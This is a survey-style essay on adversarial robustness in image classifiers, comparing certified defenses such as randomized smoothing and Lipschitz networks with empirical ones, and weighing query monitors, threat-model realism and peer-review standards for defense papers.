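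In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) then trained the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes, which they found with a search much like projected gradient descent. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at three radii.

| Method | Year | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with a differential-privacy proof | 2018 | 16% | not reported | not reported |
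| Randomized smoothing with the tighter proof | 2019 | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| Best specially trained smoothing method at each radius | by 2022 | 57% | 44.6% | 23.4% |
| Public diffusion model and public classifier | 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| Classifier trained on the denoiser's mistakes | 2025 | 74% | 64% | 29% |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so 74% has a standard error of more than 4 points and isn't clearly higher than 71.1%. Hedayatnia and colleagues also reran the 2022 method with a smaller, fine-tuned classifier and got 68% at radius 0.5 and 59% at radius 1.0, which is better evidence of progress.

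Diffusion models still led on ImageNet in May 2026. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that beat every other kind in its comparison except the diffusion pipelines, though it ran 9 to 12 times faster than they did. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at a radius of 1.5 as better than all its baselines, but Hedayatnia and colleagues had already certified 56% at that radius.

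Another family of methods needs no random noise. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe networks with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change to its input. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two highest class scores, the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_2}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

With $L=1$ and a gap of 1 between the scores, the radius is about 0.71, and computing it takes a single run of the network. For an ordinary network, the easily calculated bound on $L$ is too large for the certificate to be useful, so designers build each layer to keep $L$ at 1. In most earlier work, these networks had at most about 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 by up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz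 networks.

Certified methods still trail empirical ones under the same threat model. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.5 on total change, the 2022 method certified 65.5% of images after fine-tuning. Under the same limit, DiffPure kept 79.45% accuracy against Lee and Kim's improved attack, about 14 points more.

The gap is wider under the usual per-pixel limit of 8/255. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a total change of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, so a smoothing certificate needs at least that radius to cover every allowed change. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 46.6% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.0, and the share can only fall as the radius grows. Their certificates therefore guarantee less than 46.6% at 8/255, while the best adversarially trained network classifies 73.71% of images correctly under attack at that limit. *Learning Better Certified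 Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz networks as the strongest certified methods at 8/255.

### What certificates cost and leave out

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds because it needed only 100 noisy copies of the image. The 2022 diffusion version used 10,000 copies for each ImageNet certificate and passed each copy through two models with a combined 857 million parameters. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still uses 10,000 copies.

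The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, we can only be confident that $p$ is at least about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8 times $\sigma$. More noise allows a larger radius but destroys more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet images at a radius of 3, but the noise this required reduced accuracy without any attack to 44%.

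A certified radius that sounds large can be tiny for a large image. An ImageNet classifier typically receives 150,528 pixel values. If an attacker raises or lowers each of them by 1 out of 255, nobody will see the change, but its Euclidean size is about 1.52 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 or 1.0 doesn't rule out this attack.

Smoothing certificates also apply to an ideal classifier that takes infinitely many votes. A real classifier has to stop after perhaps 100, and an attacker can often make it abstain by aiming for images on which the vote is nearly tied. Lucas and colleagues found that resubmitting the same image also works against smoothing, even when each prediction is a vote over 100 noisy copies of the image.

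A certificate for small changes to every pixel gives little assurance about a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign, so other threat models need their own proofs. *CertMask* (2025), for instance, certifies ImageNet classifiers against square patches that cover 1% to 3% of the image.

Certification is even harder for free text. A proof requires an exact set of allowed changes and an exact test for whether the output has changed. For a classifier, the test is whether the label stays the same. But a chatbot can refuse the same request in thousands of ways, and Schwinn and colleagues point out that no standard distance measure captures whether two answers mean the same thing. Certification also takes more computation for language models because of their size. Researchers have certified text classifiers against a limited number of edits, but an attacker who can write any prompt isn't bound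 by such a limit.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, mainly because a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. They imagine a classifier that gives the same answer to every input with a probability of 0.75. Smoothing would certify all its answers, although most of them would be wrong. An adversarial example can also receive a certificate if it lies far enough inside the region of the wrong class. Cullen and colleagues conclude that users can't tell from a certificate whether someone has tampered with the input.

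Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers who see a certificate learn where not to search, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They think the word "guarantee" may lead companies to neglect other protections, and call the result "security theater". Software can also be insecure even when the proof behind it is correct. Researchers have broken implementations of differential privacy by exploiting how computers round numbers, so Cullen and colleagues want openly audited code.

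No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared, but Cullen and colleagues answer two possible objections themselves. The first is that a partial guarantee is still an improvement. They reply that false confidence could outweigh the benefit. The second is that certificates are for experts at this stage and clearer explanations can come later. They reply that experts also need to know the limits, and that people without technical training will eventually rely on the results. Brau and colleagues, who favor certified networks, accept the main point. They write that a model that is confidently wrong about an input will remain confidently wrong on nearby inputs, and that no current method can certify correctness.

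This point weakens claims about deployed systems more than it weakens published results. Certified accuracy counts only test images that the model classifies correctly, so a classifier that always gives the same answer would score badly.

Even in deployment, a certificate is more informative than Cullen and colleagues suggest. If a system certifies its answer for an altered image out to radius $R$, and the attacker moved the image by less than $R$, then the original lies inside the certified region and the attack didn't change the answer. Wong and Kolter had made this argument for their own method, while noting that the network might be wrong about both images. A certified adversarial example can therefore exist only if the attacker moved the image by at least $R$ or used a kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds for attackers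 who respect the limit. Whether real attackers will do so is still disputed, and a proof about the network can't settle it.

### Did researchers change sides?

Some of the people best known for certified work also continued to do empirical research. Hein and Andriushchenko published guarantees in 2017 and later helped build RobustBench. Hein also helped create AutoAttack. Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many defenses, helped write the 2022 paper on diffusion denoisers. In his talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* that year, Carlini named certified robustness on ImageNet as the result that surprised him most.

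Researchers working on the two kinds of defense also borrow from each other. Hedayatnia and colleagues improved a certified defense with a form of adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* trains networks to imitate other networks that are robust but uncertified, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) builds on the same idea.

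There is some evidence that the demand pushed researchers toward certified methods. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) states that the contest between attacks and defenses "has led researchers to consider" certified robustness. A single survey of certified robustness cites 162 defense papers, so the field clearly became large, but that doesn't show that researchers gave up empirical defenses to join it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* notes that methods with meaningful guarantees for small models often scale poorly, which forces researchers to work on them repeatedly. This would produce many papers even if few researchers switched from empirical defenses.

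On this evidence, certified research grew alongside empirical research. Repeated failures of empirical defenses motivated it, and the adaptive-attack standard probably made proofs more attractive to authors, but nobody appears to have counted how many researchers switched. Randomized smoothing is the clearest sign that expectations affected the work itself. Cohen and colleagues mention two earlier papers, from 2017 and 2018, that proposed similar methods as empirical defenses, without proofs. After 2019, researchers who developed the idea could report a certified radius instead of asking reviewers to trust their attacks.

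## Does the standard assume an unrealistic attacker?

Some critics accept adaptive attacks but object to the attacker that researchers usually assume. This attacker has a copy of the model, can run it without limit, and may change every pixel by a small amount. The adaptive-attack standard doesn't require all of this, so if the usual attacker is unrealistic, researchers could assume a different one and keep the standard.

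### Models in isolation

Eykholt and colleagues note that researchers test defenses by taking a model out of the system it belongs to and giving the attacker direct, unrestricted access to it. The defender has one chance to deploy a defense and can't respond once the attack begins. The defense must also withstand "future attacks that may be developed", as Athalye and colleagues put it in 2018.

Eykholt and colleagues argue that companies don't deploy models this way. A deployed model is a small part of a system that can log queries, slow or block suspicious users, and alert staff. An attacker with complete access to the model would often have already caused a more serious security breach.

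Their main example is an attack that Xu, Hao and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2023. A doctor or nurse hides a request for a patient's record among other requests to avoid alerting the software that looks for improper access. The attack assumes white-box access to this software, which hospital staff outside the IT department would be unlikely to have. In a weaker version, the attacker knows only 30% of a week's access log, but that is still 24,749 requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 in a week, plus any they saw colleagues make. IT staff might have the necessary access, but they could bypass the software.

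Eykholt and colleagues conclude from this that the usual threat model has led researchers to neglect defenses outside the model itself. They found that all 31 evasion defenses in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used open-source library, either filter inputs or modify the model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a programming library will naturally contain defenses that a programmer can attach to a model, and not others such as a company's rules for suspending accounts.

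They also reviewed four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. Security researchers carried out three of the attacks, and criminals carried out the fourth, a tax fraud in China that used deepfakes to fool a face-recognition system. In most cases, people outside the company could query the model freely, and Eykholt and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had tried to stop them. They concluded that attackers usually have to probe a model before they can fool it, and that a defender could watch for the probing.

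### Watching for suspicious queries

An attacker usually tries many slightly different versions of one picture on an image classifier. A query monitor stores recent queries and raises an alarm when a new one is too similar to an earlier one, so it doesn't have to detect whether any single image is adversarial.

Eykholt and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 with two versions of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, one trained in the ordinary way and the other with adversarial training. They attacked each version with projected gradient descent and with the gradient-free Square Attack, and ran 100 trials of each combination. Without a monitor, every attack succeeded, after an average of 7 to 72 queries.

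They then added one of three monitors, each storing the last 50 queries. One measured the largest pixel difference between two images. The other two compared short codes, called hashes, that tend to match when images are similar. One of the hash-based monitors used the method from *Blacklight* (2020), a query monitor that later appeared at USENIX Security. The attacker had to fool the classifier before the monitor raised an alarm. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which the attacker failed.

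| Monitor | Ordinary network, gradient attack | Ordinary network, Square Attack | Adversarially trained network, gradient attack | Adversarially trained network, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixel difference | 65 | 66 | 94 | 76 |
| General-purpose hash | 51 | 83 | 87 | 92 |
| Blacklight's hash | 59 | 76 | 93 | 87 |

A monitor and a robust model can reinforce each other. The monitors did better when they protected the adversarially trained network, because the attacker needed more queries and had more chances to get caught. The gradient attack beat the pixel-difference monitor only in the first round, before there was anything to compare.

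Without a monitor, the attacker always succeeded, which is puzzling for the adversarially trained network. In a standard test with a limit of 8/255, the same network kept 51.59% accuracy against projected gradient descent, so an attacker who obeyed the limit should have failed on many images. The trials may have let small steps add up to more than the limit. Successful gradient attacks took about seven rounds on average, and seven steps of 2/255 could move a pixel by 14/255. This would have little effect on the monitors' results, because the monitors usually caught the gradient attack by the second or third round.

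A larger problem is that a real white-box attacker doesn't need to query the defender's copy of the model. They can prepare the image on a private computer and submit only the finished version, so the monitor has nothing to compare it with. The gradient columns therefore describe an odd attacker, who receives gradients from the company's own service. Eykholt and colleagues admit that a service is very unlikely to provide them. The Square Attack columns are more relevant, and there the monitors won 66 to 92 trials.

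An attacker without the parameters might still avoid the monitor by training a substitute model and attacking that instead. Eykholt and colleagues mention this possibility but don't test a solution. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems. It rates attacks through a substitute model as the most realistic and threatening kind, because the attacker contacts the real system only to deliver the finished input.

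An attacker who knows about the monitor and adapts to it can largely defeat it. Eykholt and colleagues reply that adapting takes time and perhaps money, and that a wrong guess about the monitor will set off an alarm. Meanwhile, the defender can tighten limits or block the account. Researchers can test this claim about delay with adaptive attacks too. Instead of robust accuracy, they would report how many more queries or hours a well-informed attacker needs. Eykholt and colleagues don't estimate how much delay a company would need to respond.

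Monitors can also raise false alarms. Because one person can open several accounts, a careful monitor has to compare queries from all users, and harmless queries from different people might look alike. Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight's method on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands, and it raised no false alarms. But these were research collections, and a real service may receive the same popular picture from thousands of people. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar, and that monitors that compare one query with another are vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

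Some of the researchers who established the adaptive-attack standard had already worked on this type of defense. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a query monitor and designed attacks to get past it. They called this approach "more realistic for many black-box settings" and thought it gave defenders a much-needed advantage. They evidently saw no conflict between adaptive attacks and defenses outside the model.

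### The rules of the game

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made a broader criticism in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, six years before Eykholt and colleagues. They thought that defense papers mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any particular security problem. In the usual game, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers and looked for a real product or service that the rules would fit.

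They sorted attackers by what they may submit, and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic example |
|---|---|
| A copy that nobody can distinguish from the original | None found |
| A visibly altered copy with the same content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, altered to avoid copyright detection |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
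| Anything that carries a required message or function | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A false face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Many papers justified their work by warning that someone could alter a stop sign and make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead. This requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any weather. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway, because signs sometimes blow down. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise finds it unclear how the usual threat model applies to deployed vision systems.

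A more realistic threat model could also make some defenses look worse. The standard attacker knows more than most real attackers but has much less freedom to change the input. Gilmer and colleagues took the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken under the usual per-pixel limit, and altered only the background around each digit. The digits remained easy to read, but accuracy fell to 0%. The researchers also drew a line across each image at a random angle, without using the model's parameters or training data. This took a median of six queries to cause an error, which would give a monitor little time to react.

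It also matters who moves first. Researchers usually assume that the defender commits to a model and the attacker then studies it. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train a new model to recognize them. In spam filtering, both sides keep adapting. Some of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 might have been useful in a repeated contest like this, though nobody had tested them that way. Gilmer and colleagues thought that clearer rules might have prevented some of the cycle of proposed and broken defenses.

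They recommended that security papers start from a real system and consider protections outside the classifier, such as a voice assistant notifying its owner of every command. But they didn't use realism to excuse weak testing, and they warned that the 18 defenses broken by then had relied on the limitations of standard attacks. One of the five, Ian Goodfellow, also helped write the strict evaluation guidelines of 2019.

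### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. Several of the researchers worked at technology companies, and one described how Facebook blocks spam. Its system has four layers. The first tries to stop automated activity, the second looks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third looks for abnormal behavior. Only the fourth examines the content itself, using the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses on different occasions.

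Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate a real website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages and sent them to human analysts. The team went through about half of these pages until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a logo or changing the style of a company's name, and nothing suggested that they had used gradients.

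The team acknowledged that they couldn't prove this, because they couldn't tell from an altered image how someone had made it. The sample may also have missed the most successful attacks. It included only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, and a strong adversarial example could make the detector classify a phishing page as safe with high confidence.

Their third case shows that attackers can succeed without gradients or many queries. In a 2021 competition, contestants could see only the scores that seven phishing detectors gave to each page. Four teams altered all ten pages so that they evaded every detector. The winners used 320 queries and relied on their knowledge of how web pages work, while the fourth-placed team used 9,982. The winning pair spent up to 42 days and the third-placed contestant, working alone, spent 12, so an attack that uses few queries can still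 take a lot of human work.

Newer papers disagree about what to conclude. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes gradient attacks as impractical against software that detects intruders on a computer network, since outsiders can't see the model's gradients and operators don't design the software to answer outsiders' queries. It relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others for the claim that nobody has concrete evidence of such attacks, so it adds little new evidence about attackers. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the same argument by pointing out that an attacker could search for weaknesses without calculating gradients. An attacker's lack of access to gradients therefore doesn't mean that a model is safe from systematic attacks.

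Attackers may also be using simple tricks only because those tricks still work. If defenders learned to stop them, some attackers would probably try more sophisticated methods. These methods might appeal to attackers partly because sending a misleading input is a normal use of the system, which is much safer than breaking into the computer it runs on (Schneier on Security, *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, 2023).

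### When robustness costs more than it saves

If attacks are rare, a company may lose more from a robust model's ordinary mistakes than it saves by stopping attackers. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, express this with a simple model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that come from attackers, and $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If every mistake costs the same, the two models are equally good when

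$$z = pA.$$

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate on clean inputs and attacks make up 1% of all inputs, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only if its accuracy on clean inputs is less than 0.95 percentage points lower. This calculation ignores the cost of training and assumes that attacks always fool the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on clean inputs.

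The figures from Eykholt and colleagues allow a less idealized calculation. Adversarial training lowered their network's ordinary accuracy from 93.07% to 82.60% but raised its accuracy under the gradient attack from 2.25% to 51.59%. The adversarially trained network would make fewer mistakes overall if

$$49.34\,p > 10.47\,(1-p),$$

which means that attacks would have to make up more than 17.5% of inputs. Few services are likely to face so many. But if a mistake caused by an attacker costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. Raff and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent loan, where the money may disappear abroad. They conclude that most companies don't need robust models at present, but that some with a lot to lose from attacks do.

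This argument is about which defense a company should buy, not how researchers should measure defenses. A company can't do the calculation without a reliable figure for accuracy under attack. If a weak test had given 80% instead of 51.59%, adversarial training would have looked worthwhile at a much lower rate of attack.

### Kerckhoffs' principle and worst-case measurement

People who defend the standard's assumptions about the attacker often appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle. Its main justification is practical. If security depends on hiding a design, one leak can make every copy of the system vulnerable, and the owner can't quickly replace the design. The principle allows a secret that the owner can easily replace, but Carlini and colleagues also require that an attacker can't work out the secret by querying the system. AI-Guardian's secret trigger did not meet this second requirement.

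A model's parameters don't fit these conditions well either. Replacing them usually means retraining the model, and an attacker can often imitate the model by collecting its answers. Parameters can also leak. In one of the ATLAS cases, researchers found that the face-recognition company Clearview AI had accidentally exposed source code and login credentials, which could have given an attacker access to information about its model. Eykholt and colleagues rightly classify this as an ordinary security failure, but such failures happen, and a company may want to know how its model would perform after one.

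Kerckhoffs' principle, however, concerns what the attacker knows, so it doesn't require evaluators to allow unlimited queries. A query limit can work even when everyone knows about it. Eykholt and colleagues compare such limits to a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. Attackers know the rule but still can't keep guessing. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social network might ban someone after a single attempt to post a prohibited image, which would make limited queries a reasonable assumption. The principle therefore rules out a monitor that works only while it is secret, but allows one that still causes a useful delay once attackers know about it.

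The other main reply is that a white-box test measures a model's weaknesses and doesn't predict how criminals will behave. Schwinn and colleagues say white-box access became the most common setting because it allows the strongest attacks and so measures robustness most accurately. A defense that survives a competent white-box attacker should also survive a weaker one under the same limits, but the reverse isn't true.

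Measurement of this kind is useful even if no attacker exists. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure:

$$1-\left(1-10^{-9}\right)^{10^6}\approx 0.001$$

Someone who deliberately searches for the failure may find it much sooner. The designer of a self-driving car would want to know about such a failure even if no one plans to exploit it.

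This reply justifies white-box tests of models but doesn't answer the complaint about systems. If researchers test only the model, their results leave out the attacks that a monitor stops or slows down. Evaluators could report two results, one for the model alone against a white-box attacker and one for the whole system against an attacker who knows its design but has to use its normal interface. The first would show how well the model resists attacks if the outer protections fail, and the second would show how much those protections add.

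### Do reviewers accept narrower threat models?

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues already say that a paper about protecting a particular spam filter from outsiders needs a very different evaluation from one about the worst-case safety of a self-driving car. But their detailed advice covers only white-box evaluations, so authors who propose a query monitor have less guidance on what reviewers should accept.

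There is some evidence that reviewers accept narrower threat models. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks and defenses for machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 24 were about defenses, and most of these assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge, but at least two considered attackers with limited knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues expected some readers to object that such work violates Kerckhoffs' principle, but thought it valuable because attackers with limited knowledge are a likely threat. Blacklight also appeared at one of these conferences, in 2022. Work on query monitors has continued since. *AdvQDet* (2024), for example, focuses on attackers without access to the model because most companies keep their models secret.

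The evidence on the other side is mostly testimony, such as Carlini's remark that conferences had rejected some good papers with limited threat models. Eykholt and colleagues describe two ICLR rejections, but these don't settle the question because both papers proposed ordinary model-level defenses. Nobody appears to have counted how many papers on monitoring or access limits reviewers rejected, or how many of those they rejected because the attacker seemed too weak.

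Researchers may also avoid system-level defenses because they lack a good way to study them. Raff and colleagues know of no readily available benchmark for testing a whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only 20% of the 88 papers included experiments on real machine-learning systems, and companies rarely reveal how theirs work. University researchers can download CIFAR-10 and a ResNet, but not Facebook's four layers. Changing what reviewers expect wouldn't remove this obstacle, though companies could reduce it by publishing outlines of their systems or letting researchers test them safely.

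## Were sound defenses rejected along with the broken ones?

The adaptive-attack standard may have reduced the number of published defenses, but that did no harm if the missing papers described defenses that didn't work. The field already had plenty of papers. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that researchers had written more than nine thousand papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very limited progress. The standard was an overcorrection only if reviewers rejected defenses that do improve robustness, or if researchers abandoned ideas that would have worked with more development.

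### One success against every attack

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* argues that reviewers hold the two kinds of paper to unequal standards. An attack paper can make its point by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions. Reviewers expect a defense to hold up across many models, datasets and attackers without making the model much slower or less accurate. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$, and a set $S$ of allowed changes, the two claims are

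$$\text{attack: } f(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ for some } \delta\in S \qquad\qquad \text{defense: } f(x+\delta)=y \text{ for every } \delta\in S$$

One altered image proves the first claim and refutes the second, but no number of failed attacks can prove the second.

Attackers need only one success, and they can also choose the setting in which to look for it. The paper's example is attacks that reconstruct private training data from gradients shared during training. These attacks often work best when the gradient comes from a single training example, while a defense has to work in ordinary use too. Eykholt and colleagues find similar leniency toward the hospital attack they criticize. Its success rate on the requests added as cover was 100% with the whole access log but 25% with 30% of the log, and the attack's designers tested only the case in which that 30% was accurate.

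The usual reply is that the burden is unequal because the papers claim different things. Authors who report 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 claim that no allowed change would fool the model on 60% of the images, so reviewers judge that claim against every allowed attack. Authors who claim less, such as resistance to outsiders with a thousand queries, have less to show. The same rule applies to attack papers. If a paper says that its attack threatens real hospitals, one success under generous assumptions isn't enough, and reviewers should say so. But that is a reason to be stricter with attack papers, and it doesn't strengthen weak evidence for a defense.

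This reply doesn't answer Eykholt and colleagues' complaint that authors can't disprove a suspected weakness when the reviewer names no attack. Experiments can't prove that a defense withstands every attack, so a reviewer who wants certainty will reject every empirical defense.

Reviewers had some reason to be suspicious, because an author's assurance was weak evidence. Carlini wrote in 2020 that the papers he and his co-authors had just examined argued at length that their results didn't come from breaking the attacker's search, but in every case they did. Still, being equally suspicious of every defense doesn't help a reviewer find the good ones.

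Requiring reviewers to name a working attack, or even run it, before rejecting a paper could protect sound defenses, but it would also let many broken ones through because no specialist had read them. Carlini says in his talk that he can tell within two days whether a defense for an image classifier works. At that rate, checking the 50 to 100 defenses that he thought each conference received would take 100 to 200 days of expert work, and few people could do it as quickly. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini agreed that the papers he co-wrote had probably broken more image-classifier defenses than everyone else's papers combined.

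Under a more practical rule, reviewers would name a test that could reduce their suspicion. They might ask how many planted adversarial examples the attack finds, as Zhang and colleagues did with the ensemble defense, or whether accuracy falls to chance when the attacker is allowed to make very large changes. Authors can often run such tests during the reply period. A good result would give the reviewer a specific reason to be less suspicious, though it wouldn't prove the defense robust.

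### A hundred invented submissions

A strict policy can reject many sound defenses and still be worth having, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a conference receives 100 defense papers, 5 of which describe sound defenses. Lenient reviewers accept 80% of the sound papers and 40% of the rest. Strict reviewers accept 40% of the sound papers and 2% of the rest.

| Policy | Sound papers accepted (of 5) | Broken papers accepted (of 95) | Share of accepted papers that are sound |
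|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4 | 38 | 10% |
| Strict | 2 | about 2 | about 50% |

The strict reviewers reject three of the five sound defenses, which looks like a serious overcorrection. But they also keep out 36 broken ones that the lenient reviewers would have published. Let $V$ be the value of publishing a sound defense and $c$ the cost of publishing a broken one. Strict review is better when

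$$2V-1.9c \;>\; 4V-38c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c \;>\; \frac{2}{36.1}\,V \approx 0.06\,V.$$

In other words, strict review wins if a broken defense does more than about 6% as much harm as a sound defense does good.

Broken defenses waste readers' time. If testing a defense takes two days, finding the sound ones among the 42 papers from the lenient conference would take 84 days, or 21 days per sound defense. At the strict conference, it would take about four days per sound defense. A broken defense can also mislead later authors. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reports that the Sabre paper compared its defense with ME-Net without mentioning that ME-Net had already been broken.

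Some broken defenses also do good, which lowers $c$. Eykholt and colleagues think AI-Guardian improved because it was published and others could examine it. If the average broken defense did more good than harm, $c$ would be negative and lenient review would always be better in this example. People may therefore disagree about strict reviewing because they disagree about how useful broken defenses are.

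The answer also depends on the other assumptions. The next table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Strict review is better if a broken defense costs more than |
|---|---|
| None | 6% of a sound one's value |
| 20 of the 100 submissions are sound | 26% |
| 50 of the 100 submissions are sound | 105% |
| Strict review discourages half of the authors with sound defenses | 8% |
| Strict review discourages all of them | 11% |
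| Authors submit each rejected paper up to two more times | 1.5% |

Whether strict reviewing was justified depends mostly on the share of submitted defenses that worked. If half of them did, it would be hard to justify. The share is unknown, but re-evaluations suggest that it was low. Two of the nine defenses from ICLR 2018 survived re-evaluation, and Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen that they chose in 2020. Reviewers had accepted these papers, and the rejected ones were presumably no better on average.

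Discouragement raises the threshold less than one might expect. If half of the authors with sound defenses stop submitting, strict reviewers will accept one sound paper instead of two, and the threshold rises from 6% to 8%. Even if all of them stop, it rises only to 11%, because the conference can lose at most the four sound papers that lenient reviewers would have accepted.

But this calculation gives every sound paper the same value. A paper that starts a new line of research may be far more valuable than one that adds a point of accuracy to an existing method, and its author may find it hardest to convince reviewers. If strict review discourages mainly those authors, $V$ is much larger for the lost papers than for the others, and a broken defense would have to do more harm to justify strict review.

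The last row assumes that authors keep trying. If the decisions are independent, a sound paper with a 40% chance of acceptance on each attempt has a 78% chance of acceptance within three attempts, while a broken paper with a 2% chance each time has only about a 6% chance. Under these assumptions, strict review delays most sound defenses but doesn't stop them. Both of the ICLR 2020 rejections that Eykholt and colleagues discuss later appeared elsewhere. But a sound defense is lost if its author gives up after one rejection, and this is the more plausible way for discouragement to do damage.

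### Two ideas that came back

In their evaluation of the ensemble defense, Zhang and colleagues mention that researchers had wrongly dismissed adversarial training and its fast version. In both cases, people lost confidence in the whole idea after an early version failed.

In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the form of adversarial training that takes the least compute, which makes each training example with a single large gradient step. Two years later, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tried this method on ImageNet. Their networks resisted single-step attacks but not attacks that took several smaller steps. They also tried training on multi-step examples, but reported that this took a lot of compute, lowered accuracy on ordinary images and didn't make the networks robust. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

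Less than a year later, Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work. They used smaller images, a stronger attack and larger networks, and found that network size mattered a great deal. The doubts of 2016 had come partly from Goodfellow, one of the method's pioneers, who had helped test it on a very difficult dataset. He and his co-authors had also guessed part of the solution. Neither strict reviewers nor the adaptive-attack standard caused those doubts, because the standard didn't exist yet.

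Researchers had better reasons to dismiss single-step adversarial training, which Raghunathan and colleagues counted among the broken defenses. A network trained this way can learn to mask its gradients, and multi-step attacks then fool it easily.

In *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that a small change could repair single-step adversarial training. They moved each image to a random point within the allowed limit before taking the step. Their CIFAR-10 network trained in six minutes and kept about 45% accuracy against projected gradient descent, nearly the same as Mądry and colleagues' network, which needed much more computation. Under AutoAttack, RobustBench measured 43% for the fast network and 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network. The fast method could still fail suddenly during training, with accuracy under a multi-step attack dropping to zero within minutes.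 Wong and colleagues ran a short multi-step attack during training to detect this failure, and stopped training when it happened.

The two revivals show that a successful attack on one version of a defense is weak evidence against similar versions. Researchers can also lose a lot by giving up early, since adversarial training later gained almost 30 points on CIFAR-10. But neither revival is a case of false rejection, because ICLR accepted Mądry and colleagues' paper in 2018 and the fast version in 2020, the same year it rejected the two defenses that Eykholt and colleagues discuss. Strong attacks also helped both ideas recover by giving other researchers a reason to believe the results.

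A third idea has been revived with more modest success. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke a group of networks combined by an error-correcting code. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, changed the architecture and made the networks more diverse. They report that this version resists adaptive attacks better than an ordinary group of networks, and that a special form of adversarial training improves it further. So far these results rest on the designers' own attacks, the same kind of evidence that failed for the earlier version.

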